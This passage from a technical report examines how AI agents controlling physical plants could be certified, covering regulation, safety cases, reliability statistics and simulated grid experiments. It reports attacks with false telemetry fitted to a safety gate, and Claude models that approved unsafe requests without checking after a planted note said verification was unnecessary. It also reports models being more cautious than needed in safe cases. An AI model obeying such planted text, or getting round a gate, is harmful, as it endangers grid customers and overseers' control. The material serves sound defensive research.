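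In Europe the rules are further along but unfinished. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) divides AI into four levels: systems that only process information (Level 0), assist people (Level 1), cooperate with people and act under their oversight (Level 2), or operate with little or no human intervention (Level 3). EASA proposed its first detailed specifications in November 2025. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, these cover systems that assist or cooperate with people. Comments closed in March 2026, and as of September the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

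An agent that acts alone would be Level 3, which the first proposal does not cover. EASA (2026) addressed that level and reinforcement learning in a draft concept paper in June, and took comments until 12 August. The industry's own standard, ED-324, is also pending. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a process for developing and certifying aeronautical products that contain AI, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) still lists the standard as under development.

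Nuclear regulators have written less about AI. The British, American and Canadian regulators published a joint paper in 2024 that directs developers to existing safety engineering principles and sets no acceptance limit for a learned component. The sector has long been sceptical of reliability claims for software. British inspectors don't normally accept a claim of fewer than one failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based protection system, however good its test results. Operators who need higher reliability must add a second system built on a different principle.

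The EU's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. If a safety component has "self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, the manufacturer must go to an outside body to certify it. It is debatable whether this wording covers a model that the manufacturer trains and then freezes. For self-evolving control systems in general, the regulation requires both a one-year enforcement record of safety-related decisions and limits on the machine's task and movement space, as well as a way to correct the machine at any time.

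The category depends on which component performs the safety function. If an agent chooses a robot arm's movements but a conventional light curtain stops the arm whenever someone reaches in, the light curtain performs the safety function. Manufacturers therefore have a commercial as well as an engineering reason to keep AI out of safety functions.

*Operational technology* means computers that monitor and control physical equipment. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), its Australian counterpart and other national agencies issued joint principles for using AI in these systems. The agencies tell operators to establish whether AI suits the task, test it before use, keep people able to intervene and make sure the system can fail safely. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. The guidance isn't binding, and an operator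 that follows all of it still has to determine its own failure rates and response times.

### Safety cases

Many sectors collect this material in a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use in a stated setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced the method for nuclear power in 1965.

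For the solvent tank, the top claim might be that a spill will occur no more than once in 1,000 years. Three supporting claims would cover how often overfills begin, how reliable the trip is, and how long the valve takes to close. Each needs its own evidence, such as operating history for the first, proof tests for the second and timed closures for the third. The agent's receipts could support the claim about overfills by showing which fills it ordered, but they provide no evidence about the valve.

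Feakins and colleagues criticise how AI developers have borrowed the safety case. In established practice, engineers start the safety case early in development and maintain it until the system retires, so the analysis can still change the design. Developers of advanced AI tend to write one at release, based mainly on tests that revealed no dangerous behaviour. An aircraft engine is safe because of many earlier design decisions, and firing birds into it confirms only some of them. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case that merely justifies a decision already made. The criticism applies equally to a hospital or factory that buys an agent first and asks for the safety case afterwards.

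### Can these standards cover a language-model agent?

There is a serious objection to applying any of these requirements to AI agents. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that traditional safety cases depend on clear system boundaries, a stable design and known failure modes. But a language model's behaviour varies with its instructions, and developers discover some of its abilities only after training. The model's supplier may also update it without the plant's agreement.

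The pilots' group European Cockpit Association, quoted in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, considers systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace their inputs and decisions. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 advises against AI-based fault correction at SIL 2 and above. Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, are more hopeful and propose graded certification for agents, modeled on aviation. But their survey, which includes power systems, vehicles and robots, also finds a recurring lack of safety guarantees for unfamiliar or hostile conditions, where a certificate would need them most.

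The usual reply is that the plant can avoid certifying the agent by assigning the whole safety claim to an *independent safety function*, such as the overfill trip. Engineers then need to show only that the inlet closes at 95 per cent whatever the agent commands. They have always treated ordinary control systems and human operators in much the same way, because neither is reliable enough to be the last defence. EASA applies similar reasoning to AI-based tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output.

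The reply is convincing for the solvent tank if the trip is really independent. The trip needs its own sensor, valve and logic, and the agent must not be able to change the 95 per cent limit or switch the trip to maintenance mode. If the agent has an administrator's password for both systems, they are not independent, even if the wiring diagram shows them as separate.

The demand rate is easier to overlook. The estimate of one overfill in ten years came from the old control system. If the agent causes one a year, the single-channel trip will allow a spill about once in 114 years, and the plant will need the two-channel version to get back to about one in 1,040 years. If the agent causes one a week, the low-demand formula no longer applies. A hidden fault in the single channel then leads to a spill within days, long before the next annual test, so spills occur about as often as the trip fails,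 or once in 57 years.

An agent can therefore make a plant much less safe without touching the safety function or breaking any rule in its gate. To catch this, the plant should count how often the trip acts and compare the count with the figure in the hazard analysis, which takes little effort. Two trips in the first six months would, for most practical purposes, refute an estimate of one trip in ten years, even if every receipt was in order.

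The trip also protects only against the hazard it measures. If the agent sends the wrong chemical to the tank and it reacts with the contents, the level may never reach 95 per cent. The old controller could only open and close one valve, so the original analysts had no reason to consider that mistake. An agent with access to twenty valves and the purchasing system can combine actions in ways that nobody listed. Restricting its commands to a set small enough to analyse looks like the most reliable solution, although it removes much of the flexibility the plant wanted from an agent.

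### When there is no simple safe state

A closed inlet valve is a safe state because a half-full tank can be left as it is, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-flight. A nuclear reactor still produces roughly 6 per cent of its full power as heat just after it shuts down, so it needs working pumps or some other cooling for long afterwards. Stopping a ventilator may kill the patient. In these settings the independent function can't simply switch the process off, and refusal, the gate's usual response, may itself cause harm.

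Lotto and colleagues tested this on a simulated grid with 30 connection points and six controllable generators. An attacker fed the control centre false measurements, and the security system could respond by restricting commands to suspect generators. In one mode, "Safe-local", it rejected the remote command and held the generator at its last approved output. The researchers compared 8,000 decisions at each of three levels of electricity demand with what would have happened if the same commands had passed unrestricted.

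As demand rose, the restrictions led to 15, 18 and 23 violations of the grid's limits, while the unrestricted commands led to none. At the highest demand, the grid had more generation than it could balance, with at least one generator held in "Safe-local". The violations made up less than 0.3 per cent of decisions in a simplified model, so the rate is weak evidence about a real network. It matters more that the restrictions increased violations, because a record would show each of these refusals as correct enforcement.

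Delay also did harm. When authorising commands took 0.4–0.6 seconds instead of 0.1–0.2, the average peak deviation in grid frequency grew by about half and the grid took three times as long to settle, even though the commands were identical. No run crossed the simulation's hard limits on frequency, but a grid operator would still want the specification to include the permitted delay, because a receipt with a valid signature and the right command could describe an action that came too late to help.

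Lotto and colleagues hoped to avoid harmful refusals by predicting the physical consequences of each restriction before choosing one. Their simpler prediction never changed a decision. A more detailed one changed 92 of 8,000 decisions, and grid strain was lower in 40 of those cases, higher in 49 and the same in three. On this evidence, software can't yet be relied on to find the least harmful refusal by itself.

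Their fallback for bad measurements is more concrete. If the system can't validate its current estimate of the grid's state, it may use the previous estimate for one decision period. After a second failure in a row, it must not issue new commands that depend on an estimate. An engineer can test a rule like this and ask how long the grid would remain stable under it.

If a process has to keep running, the fallback must usually be a second, simpler controller that can take over. The safety claim then depends on that controller, the mechanism that switches to it, and the condition of the process at the moment of the switch. For example, a backup flight controller that can hold an aircraft level may be unable to recover from a stall the agent has already caused.

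## How much testing a claim about rare failures needs

Safety standards set a permitted failure rate. An assessor can check whether an agent meets it by running the agent many times and counting the failures. But a good agent may not fail during the test, and the assessor then has to decide how much a test with no failures proves.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose an agent fails with probability p on each action, and the actions are *independent*, meaning that the result of one gives no information about the result of another. The chance of n clean actions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual test rules out every value of p that would give such a run less than a 5 per cent chance, so the limit lies where

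(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If an agent completes n trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. To claim at most one failure in 10,000 actions at that confidence level, an operator needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. An agent that fills a rooftop tank twice a day would take about 41 years to complete them.

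The 3/n limit means that an agent with a higher failure rate would get through n trials without a failure less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95 per cent chance of being below 3/n. If the test includes one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n and the same claim needs some 47,000 trials.

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this calculation to driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Treating each mile as a trial, a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe. This would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

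In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, Jones (2025) calls the 400 years "silly" because 100,000 cars, each driven for an hour on 250 days a year, would cover the same distance in 14 years. They would cover the 275 million miles in about five months. The arithmetic is right, but putting that many cars on public roads is already a commercial launch. If the cars were only as safe as human drivers, about three people would probably die during the 275-million-mile test.

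### Why agents break the assumptions

Suppose a supplier collects its 30,000 clean actions from 300 buildings, with 100 fillings in each. Fillings in one building share a pipe, a sensor and a water main, so they tend to succeed or fail together. Statisticians measure this with a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the fillings in a building are independent and 1 if all of them always have the same result. If ρ is 0.1, the usual correction gives an *effective sample size* of

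30,000 / (1 + (100 − 1) × 0.1) = 30,000 / 10.9 ≈ 2,750.

The upper limit is then about one failure in 920 actions, which is far from one in 10,000.

This is an approximation because the formula describes how correlation widens the margin of error around an average. A record without failures also provides no way to estimate ρ, so the 0.1 has to come from elsewhere. Another common model gives each building its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. With the same correlation, the 30,000 actions then count for about 6,900, so the supplier still falls well short.

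Both calculations also treat the buildings as independent, although all 300 run copies of the same model. Each building does two fillings a day, so it finishes its 100 in 50 days. If those days fall in May and June, the 30,000 actions include no test of what the agent does when a pipe freezes, and every copy may make the same mistake on the first cold night.

Inputs drift even within a season, as tenants change their habits or the water company alters the pressure. Updates are a bigger problem, because a new model or tool makes a different system under Zhu and Cai's definition. The 300 buildings produce about 18,000 fillings a month, so a supplier that updates its agent monthly will never collect 30,000 for any one version.

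The effect of assuming that tests are statistically independent varies widely. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, assessed a nuclear plant's protection system and found that the assumption can make claims extremely optimistic. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) reports cases where the assumption makes almost no difference and others where its effect is too large to ignore. In some cases, a record without failures supports less confidence than a record with failures, perhaps because strongly correlated tests tend to produce failure-free records whether or not the software is good.

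### Why testing can't show very high reliability

One failure in 10,000 is a modest target compared with the requirement for civil aircraft systems, which must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure over 30 years.

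Their argument against proving this by testing is simple. Take an observer with no prior opinion about a program, who has watched it run for t₀ hours without failure. The probability that it will run for another t hours without failure is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of running for a thousand more. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, it would first need a billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 114,000 years.

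Fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns. In one military control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time rose almost twelvefold while the estimated time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. Testers find the frequent faults first, and the remaining ones are harder to find and improve reliability less when fixed. A supplier's good record doesn't make up for too little testing either. If a development method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should still allow a 1 in 12 chance that the next product falls short.

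Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached the same conclusion at NASA. If software has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running in parallel would take 114 years, on average, to produce one failure.

A popular way to reduce the testing needed to support a claim about rare failures is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions vote. If two versions each fail once in 10,000 hours, and their failures are independent, they will almost never fail together. But suppose they actually fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures, and an engineer who concluded that the failures were independent would understate the system's failure rate by a factor of several hundred. In an experiment by Knight and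 Leveson, 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Butler and Finelli found an exception. If a program receives one input a day and testers can check each response in a tenth of a second, they could reach the same target in about 1.3 years. Many agents also act rarely, but testing them could take longer because a language-model agent may need minutes for one task, and someone must still determine whether each result was right.

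### Starting from earlier evidence

These calculations mostly ignore what engineers know before the test. Bayesian statistics includes that knowledge as a *prior*, a set of probabilities that the results then revise. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reworked the RAND problem this way. Their assessor states a confidence θ that the car has met a design goal ε, and a lowest failure rate that any car could achieve. The method then assumes the least favourable prior that fits those statements. After n clean miles, the confidence that the death rate is no higher than p is

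θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

An assessor who is 90 per cent confident that a design's failure rate is 100 times lower than the human rate starts with odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. The driving must therefore roughly double the odds, which takes 69 million miles. An assessor who starts at 10 per cent confidence needs 476 million miles, more than RAND's figure.

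This approach does reduce the testing needed, but most of the final confidence was already assumed before the car was driven. That assumption may be reasonable for a car with a simple emergency-stop system that engineers have verified by conventional means. Starting with 90 per cent confidence is much harder to justify for a language-model agent that chooses its own tools. Jones quotes a message in which Strigini, who co-wrote the paper, accepts that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on confidence before it.

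Assessors can also use the method to calculate how much testing an update needs. Suppose the old version has completed its 69 million miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, the new version needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80 per cent sure, it needs 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because the assessor's strong belief in the design applied only to the old version.

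Missing detail in the records can make a Bayesian claim too optimistic. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) studied a monitor that allows or blocks a car's planned movements, much as a gate does. It can fail by blocking a safe movement or by allowing a dangerous one. If the log records a failure without its type, the assessor can regain 95 per cent confidence after enough clean decisions. If the log gives the type, an assessor with the same limited prior knowledge may never regain it, because a good monitor might almost never fail in that way. A gate's log should therefore distinguish wrong approvals from wrong refusals, even though the extra detail may weaken the operator's claim.

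### Lesser events, barriers and stages

Another reply is to count less severe events, which happen more often. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a few million miles without an injury or crash could support a claim about how often these events occur. Human drivers cause about 70 reported injuries for every death, so a low injury rate seems to imply a low death rate.

The inference works only if that ratio also holds for the new driver. A car that never bumps a bollard but occasionally fails to detect a lorry at motorway speed would have few injuries per mile and too many deaths. Zhao and colleagues reject safety claims based on a fall in how often human drivers have to take over, although they consider the trend useful for planning. Using levels above 92 per cent to warn of overflows in the tank has a similar weakness, because a sensor stuck at 40 per cent would record no warnings before the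 flood. A fall in minor events is therefore only weak support for a safety claim, although a rise is a good reason to doubt one.

Simple barriers reduce the amount of testing the most. Showing directly that the tank overflows at most once in 10 million fillings would take 30 million trials without an overflow. If the agent causes an overfill once in 10,000 fillings and a separate float valve fails once in 1,000 demands, the two together meet the target. Testing them separately takes about 33,000 trials, and a technician can do the 3,000 valve trials by lifting the float.

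Multiplying the failure probabilities is valid only if there are no common-cause failures. Testing can't rule these out at such low failure rates, for the reason Butler and Finelli give, so the case against them has to rest on engineering. A float valve with no electronics shares few causes of failure with a language model, though freezing water could still cause both to fail.

Operators can also expand use in stages. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called "confidence bootstrapping", in which safe operation at each stage supports a prediction about a limited period ahead. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 30,000 clean fillings give a 91 per cent chance that the next 3,000 will also be clean, but only a 50 per cent chance for the next 30,000. Small stages limit how many buildings are exposed when a failure happens and give the operator a chance to stop, although they don't change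 the chance of a failure somewhere along the way. Staging works well when a failure does minor damage, such as wetting a carpet. It protects poorly against a fault that kills someone the first time it appears, or one that stays hidden until every building has the agent.

### R-BED and evidence after an update

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system. The operator chooses a maximum failure rate before testing. A claim counts as "Supported" only if the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for the failure rate is at or below that maximum. If the interval extends above the maximum, the claim is "Unresolved", which the method never treats as safe.

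In an invented example, testers try to make a customer-service agent issue larger refunds than it is allowed to, and the maximum acceptable success rate for these attempts is 10 per cent. None of 25 attempts succeeds, but the upper confidence limit on the rate is 13.7 per cent, so the claim is Unresolved. After the operator adds a check outside the model, none of 60 attempts succeeds and the upper confidence limit falls to 6 per cent.

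Srivastava isn't fully consistent about the calculation. The example uses two-sided intervals, whose upper limit after n trials without a failure is about 3.7/n, while a separate table uses the one-sided limit of about 3/n. Showing that the failure rate is at most 10 per cent takes 29 trials without a failure using the one-sided limit, or 36 using the two-sided interval. An operator should choose between them before seeing the results.

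For updates, each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how much it depends on them. The default consequences are:

| Evidence's dependence on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Relevant | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Peripheral | No effect | No effect | Review |

A major model update would therefore invalidate the refund test, and the claim would return to Unresolved. This is more practical than discarding all evidence after every change. But someone has to decide what counts as a patch, and a one-line edit to an agent's instructions could alter many of its decisions. The method also has no rule for small patches that add up.

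Srivastava describes the table as illustrative and says "independent prospective validation does not exist" for the method. The paper lists seven hypotheses for others to test, including whether reviewers would agree on a claim's status and whether the rules would block the right decisions.

*agent-risk* (2026) proposes measuring what an update changes. The operator runs the old and new decision rules on recorded inputs and gathers new evidence only where the two rules choose different actions. If they differ in 2 per cent of fillings, about 1,200 independent trials of those fillings without a failure would show that the change adds at most one failure in 20,000 fillings overall. The comparison works only up to the first different action in each recorded sequence, because after that the tank would have held a different amount of water and the recorded readings would no longer apply.

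## Simulation experiments and the problem of shared data

Unlike a replay of recorded inputs, a simulation can calculate how the tank or the grid would respond to an untried action. The experimenter also knows the simulation's true state exactly, as no one can in a real plant, and can hide it from the agent and its gate. Xia used such a hidden state to measure how often a gate approves unsafe actions when its data is false.

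### A grid with a hidden true state

The study simulates a standard test layout of a local electricity network with 123 connection points, or buses. Xia added 26 solar installations with a combined capacity of 8.13 megawatts. At midday they can produce enough power to raise the voltage. The study's limit is 5 per cent above the nominal voltage, or 126 volts on a 120-volt supply. To keep the voltage below this limit, the operator caps the output of some installations.

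The agent asks the operator to raise those caps. Each of the 1,654 requests covers a group of two to five installations that the operator has limited to at most a fifth of their available power. Xia sized the requests to be difficult. About half would push the highest voltage slightly over the limit, and the rest would leave it no more than 1 per cent below the limit.

Two models of the network run side by side. One represents the true grid, which only the evaluator can see. The other is the operator's *digital twin*, a computer model built from the utility's records of cables, connections and equipment settings. Real operators have few instruments on networks like this, so software estimates the voltage at every point from substation measurements, demand forecasts and reports that the solar installations send through cloud services. Both the agent and the gate use this *state estimate*.

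The gate works in three steps:

1. Statistical tests look for measurements that don't fit the others.
2. The twin calculates how much the request would raise the voltage at each point, and adds this to the estimated voltage there.
3. The gate approves the request if the highest result is within the limit.

The gate did well with honest data. It approved 3 per cent of unsafe requests, all of them less than 0.5 per cent over the limit, and refused 3 per cent of safe ones.

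### What happened with false telemetry

Xia then gave an attacker control of the reports from the solar installations. The gate approved 95 per cent of the 147 unsafe requests in this part of the study, and its statistical tests flagged none of the ones it approved. It had applied its rule correctly every time, so each approval could have produced a valid receipt. In terms of the common-cause calculation for the overfill trip, the agent and the gate shared nearly all their possible causes of failure.

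Xia compared several remedies. The table shows the percentage of requests in each group. The third column covers an honest mistake, where the utility's records list a solar installation on the wrong one of the network's three *phases* (the separate live conductors that carry the power).

| Check | Unsafe approved, false telemetry | Unsafe approved, wrong phase record | Safe refused, honest data |
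|---|---|---|---|
| Digital twin with data tests | 95 | 42 | 3 |
| The same, with a 0.5% safety margin | 71 | 13 | 51 |
| The same, with a 1% safety margin | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| Second reading from the solar channel | 94 | 41 | 3 |
| Smart meters, tested for disagreement with the estimate | 58 | 40 | 4 |
| Smart meters, used to recalculate the result | 3 | 28 | 21 |
| The same, plus a small trial step | 3 | 12 | 22 |

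A wider safety margin of 1 per cent was a poor remedy because it refused every safe request and still let through 22 per cent of the unsafe ones. An attacker who knows the margin can aim just inside it. Rereading the solar channel was almost useless because the attacker repeated the false values.

The checks that worked took four voltage readings from *smart meters*, the utility's own meters at homes and solar sites. Combined with a trial step, these checks reduced unsafe approvals to 3.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 1.3 to 7.3), and none of those was seriously over the limit.

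The check also refused 22 per cent of safe requests, though that figure depends heavily on how Xia chose the requests. Without the trial step, the check refused 56 per cent of the safe requests that ended within 0.25 per cent of the limit, but only 1 per cent of those that ended 0.75 to 1 per cent below it. On an ordinary day most requests might be even further from the limit, and the check would then refuse very few. An operator who often works close to the limit would notice the refusals.

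### Letting the meter overrule the estimate

The same meters let through 58 per cent of unsafe requests when the gate used them to look for disagreement and 3 per cent when it used them to recalculate the result. The successful check ignores the estimated voltage and asks whether, at every chosen meter,

y + Δ ≤ V_max + τ,

where y is the voltage the meter reads now, Δ is the rise the twin predicts from the request, V_max is the limit, and τ is a tolerance that Xia set to zero in the main tests.

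In a hypothetical case on the 120-volt supply, the true voltage at one house is 125.2 volts. The request would raise it by 1.4 volts to 126.6, above the limit of 126, but false telemetry has lowered the estimate of the current voltage to 124.2.

- The ordinary gate calculates 124.2 + 1.4 = 125.6 and approves.
- The meter reads slightly low, at 125.0. The independent check calculates 125.0 + 1.4 = 126.4 and refuses.
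- A test for disagreement compares 125.0 with 124.2. The gap of 0.8 volts is only about twice the meter's typical error, so the test would probably let it pass.

A fourth option is to feed the meter readings into the state estimate along with everything else. More data usually improves the estimate, but the estimator computes the best compromise among all its measurements, and the meters supply only a few of them. In Xia's tests, the compromise typically removed only 16 per cent of the false shift at the metered points. In the example, the estimate would rise from 124.2 to about 124.4, the predicted result would be 125.8, and the gate would approve the request. When Xia tuned both methods to refuse the same share of safe requests, the estimator approved 32 per cent of unsafe requests and the direct check approved 8 per cent.

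The direct check also guarantees a maximum voltage. If a house's meter reads at most 0.4 volts low and the twin underestimates the voltage rise by at most 0.1 volts, an approved request can't take that house above 126.5 volts, however false the solar reports are. An auditor can confirm this with one addition per meter.

The guarantee covers only the metered points, so the gate should select the points where the request will raise the voltage most. When it selected those with the highest estimated voltage after the request, unsafe approvals rose from 3 to 15 per cent, because the false data could make it miss the point in danger. Adding meters reduces unsafe approvals, but each one adds another chance that a reading error will block a safe request. With the trial step included, going from one meter to sixteen cut unsafe approvals from 19 to 0.2 per cent and raised refusals of safe requests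 from 11 to 37 per cent.

### Attacks fitted to the gate

The false data in these tests was designed to get past the ordinary gate, which made the independent check's task easy. Xia therefore let the attacker adapt. This attacker knew each gate's rule and which meters the gate would read, but not what the readings would be.

The first version of the independent check approved 87 per cent of unsafe requests because the twin had calculated Δ, the predicted rise, partly from the solar installations' own reports. Xia changed the twin to start from the caps the operator had set. After the change, attacks fitted to the independent check got 20 per cent of unsafe requests through it, while attacks fitted to the estimator, which had the same meters, got 78 per cent through. Most of the independent check's remaining failures were small. It approved 1.7 per cent of the requests that would exceed the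 limit by more than 0.5 per cent.

The 20 per cent isn't an upper bound, because the attacker chose from a fixed set of methods. The episode is a good argument for listing every input to a safety check and asking where each one comes from, since Xia had designed this check to be independent and still missed an input.

Honest mistakes in the records were harder to deal with than falsified telemetry. If the records list a solar installation on the wrong phase, the twin predicts the rise in the wrong place. The smart meters don't solve this, because the utility uses the same records to decide which phase each meter is on. The recalculation alone still approved 28 per cent of unsafe requests.

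The trial step reduced this to 12 per cent. The operator releases a quarter or half of the requested power, reads the meters again and compares the change with the prediction. A meter that always reads 0.3 volts low does not affect the comparison, since the error cancels in the subtraction. The trial step did almost nothing against falsified telemetry when Xia used it alone, because the twin's prediction of the change was roughly right and only its starting point was wrong. An operator therefore needs both checks, and has to count the trial step as an action that could breach the limit.

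### Claude agents in the loop

Xia also put three of Anthropic's Claude models (Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) in the agent's place for 1,500 runs. The models could consult the estimate and the twin, read up to twelve smart meters, try one small step, and then approve all or part of a request, refuse it or pass it to a person. Each tool labelled the source of its data.

Xia expected the models to fail in the same way as the ordinary gate, but they didn't. With no gate and no instruction to check, they read the smart meters in 89 to 100 per cent of runs. None of their decisions on 174 unsafe requests with false telemetry caused a violation, whereas a simple script that trusted the estimate carried out every request. The models were also more cautious than necessary, releasing 68 to 76 per cent of the power requested in safe cases. The independent gate released 96 per cent when it checked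 the trusting script.

This is encouraging, although the test made checking easy. An agent may have no reason to suspect anything if its tools don't include a second source or don't label the first.

The checking was also voluntary. In some runs, Xia added a note from the company managing the solar installations saying that verification was not required. Haiku then fully approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading twelve meters, all at the installations making the request and none where the twin predicted the largest rise. Opus ignored the note. The independent gate, applied to the same decisions, blocked all three approvals.

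Written instructions were not a reliable substitute for the gate. When Xia put the checking procedure in the prompt, violations caused by wrong phase records fell from four to one for Haiku but rose from one to four for Sonnet and from none to two for Opus, out of 23 unsafe requests each. The differences are not statistically significant, but they may reflect the coarser rules in the prompt, which let through requests that the gate's statistical tests would have flagged.

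In a final experiment, Haiku and Sonnet received the independent gate as a tool. In one version, using it was optional. In the other, the grid carried out an approval only if it came with a token from the tool for exactly those caps.

| Model | Used the tool when voluntary | Violations, voluntary | Violations, mandatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 93% of runs | 10 of 164 | 12 of 164 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 100% of runs | 11 of 164 | 14 of 164 |

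Making the check mandatory did not reduce violations, and the small increases could easily be chance. The models already used the tool nearly every time, so requiring it changed little. Almost all the remaining violations came from requests that the tool had passed, mostly ones with wrong phase records. A log of the mandatory runs would show a valid token for every approval, including the ones that took the voltage over the limit.

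Mandatory checking is still worth having in case an agent is less careful. A script that never called the tool caused 72 violations when the check was voluntary and none when it was mandatory, though it then released no power. For the two Claude models, the requirement reduced safe output by between 2 and 5 percentage points.

### What a simulation can be used to decide

Xia's percentages come from one network, simulated at single moments, with requests deliberately placed near the limit and no communication delays. The simulation also assumed that the smart meter data had not been falsified. A utility would have to show that its meters are independent, for instance that they don't share a cloud account with the solar installations. The study is therefore strong evidence about which gate design is better, but only weak evidence about how often that gate would fail in a particular town.

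Medical device engineers draw this line using a standard called V&V 40, published by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. A model's credibility should match how much a decision relies on the model and what happens if the decision is wrong (ASME, 2026). An assessment begins with the *question of interest*, the decision someone has to make. The *context of use* then states what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. *Model influence* is the weight given to the simulation relative to that other evidence, and *decision consequence* is the harm a wrong decision could do. These two factors determine the model risk, which sets how thoroughly the model must be tested.

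The same simulation can therefore be good enough for one decision and not for another. An engineer could reasonably use Xia's results to choose which gate to try first. A utility that used the 3.1 per cent to justify removing its human operators would give the model great influence over a decision with serious consequences. *Digital Twins for Clinical Development* (2026) applies this reasoning to virtual patients, where a model needs more evidence the closer it comes to replacing a real control group.

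The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) based its own guidance on V&V 40. In *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, a presentation for manufacturers, Pathmanathan (2024) explains that the guidance adds kinds of evidence the standard largely overlooks, such as comparisons with patients. The guidance covers models based on physics or physiology but not standalone machine-learning models, so a manufacturer can use it for a simulated patient but not for the AI agent that treats the patient. It also does not specify how much credibility a submission needs.

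In *Validation of a Computational Respiratory System Model for Mechanical Ventilation*, Hennigs, Danielson and colleagues (2026) assessed a simulated patient used to test software that gradually reduces a ventilator's support. They rated the model's influence as medium, because bench tests, studies in living subjects and clinical data would also count as evidence. They rated the consequence of a wrong decision as low, because later tests, alarms and clinicians should catch an error. They required results to fall within a 90 per cent confidence interval of the reference data or have an average error of at most 10 per cent. They also made a generous exception by accepting a well-reasoned justification if neither test applied.

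The most convincing test used recordings from four ventilated patients. The researchers fitted the model to one stretch of a patient's recording, fixed the settings, and predicted a later stretch. The predictions still agreed with the recordings, but four patients can't represent an intensive care unit. All four were also on an existing automated weaning system, so the comparison provides little evidence about an agent that chooses pressures that system would never use. The team had not finished checking its code for numerical errors and says it will have to re-evaluate the validation afterward.

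The low consequence rating is debatable because it is correct only while the later safeguards remain in place. A manufacturer that shortens its bench tests because the simulation went well has changed the context of use.

### Comparing models with measurements

*Calibration* means adjusting a model until it matches a measurement. Validation needs a new measurement that was not used in the adjustment. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) sets a strict standard under which modelers must fix the model and its settings and choose an acceptance limit before they compare the prediction with an event that nobody used to build the model.

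Cheerla applied this test to models of data centres, which grid operators use to predict whether a site will stay connected when the voltage dips. On 22 July 2026, about 3,800 megawatts of data-centre load in the eastern United States switched to backup power after a single fault. Among 160 documents, Cheerla found no model of a specific data centre that had passed such a test. Of the 33 combinations of model type and behaviour for which any evidence existed, 25 were not supported by any electrical measurement. Cheerla classified the documents alone, so another reviewer might classify a few differently, but the main finding doesn't depend on the categories.

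Two studies compared a standard model with measured events, and both reported a mismatch. In one, the error with default settings was between 22 and 112 per cent. Fitting 133 parameters separately to each event cut the error to between 6.6 and 9 per cent, but a close fit is unsurprising with that many parameters, and nobody then tested the settings from one event on another.

Real sites also behave in ways that a modeller may not think to include. Some data centres counted voltage dips and disconnected after the third. Owners have since changed those settings, so a model that was right before the change is now out of date. In the July event, the first sites to disconnect raised the voltage for the others, causing more to disconnect. A gate that tested each site separately on its twin could approve every action and miss the combined effect.

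These findings bear on Xia's study, in which the twin predicted the network's highest voltage with a typical error of 0.08 per cent when the data had not been falsified. The true grid and the twin were separate models, but both ran in the same simulation program, OpenDSS. Any physics the program leaves out was missing from both, so the experiment itself had a shared-evidence failure. Xia introduced six kinds of error into the records to make the twin less perfect, but a utility would still need to compare its own twin with measured events before relying on Δ.

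### Hardware in the loop

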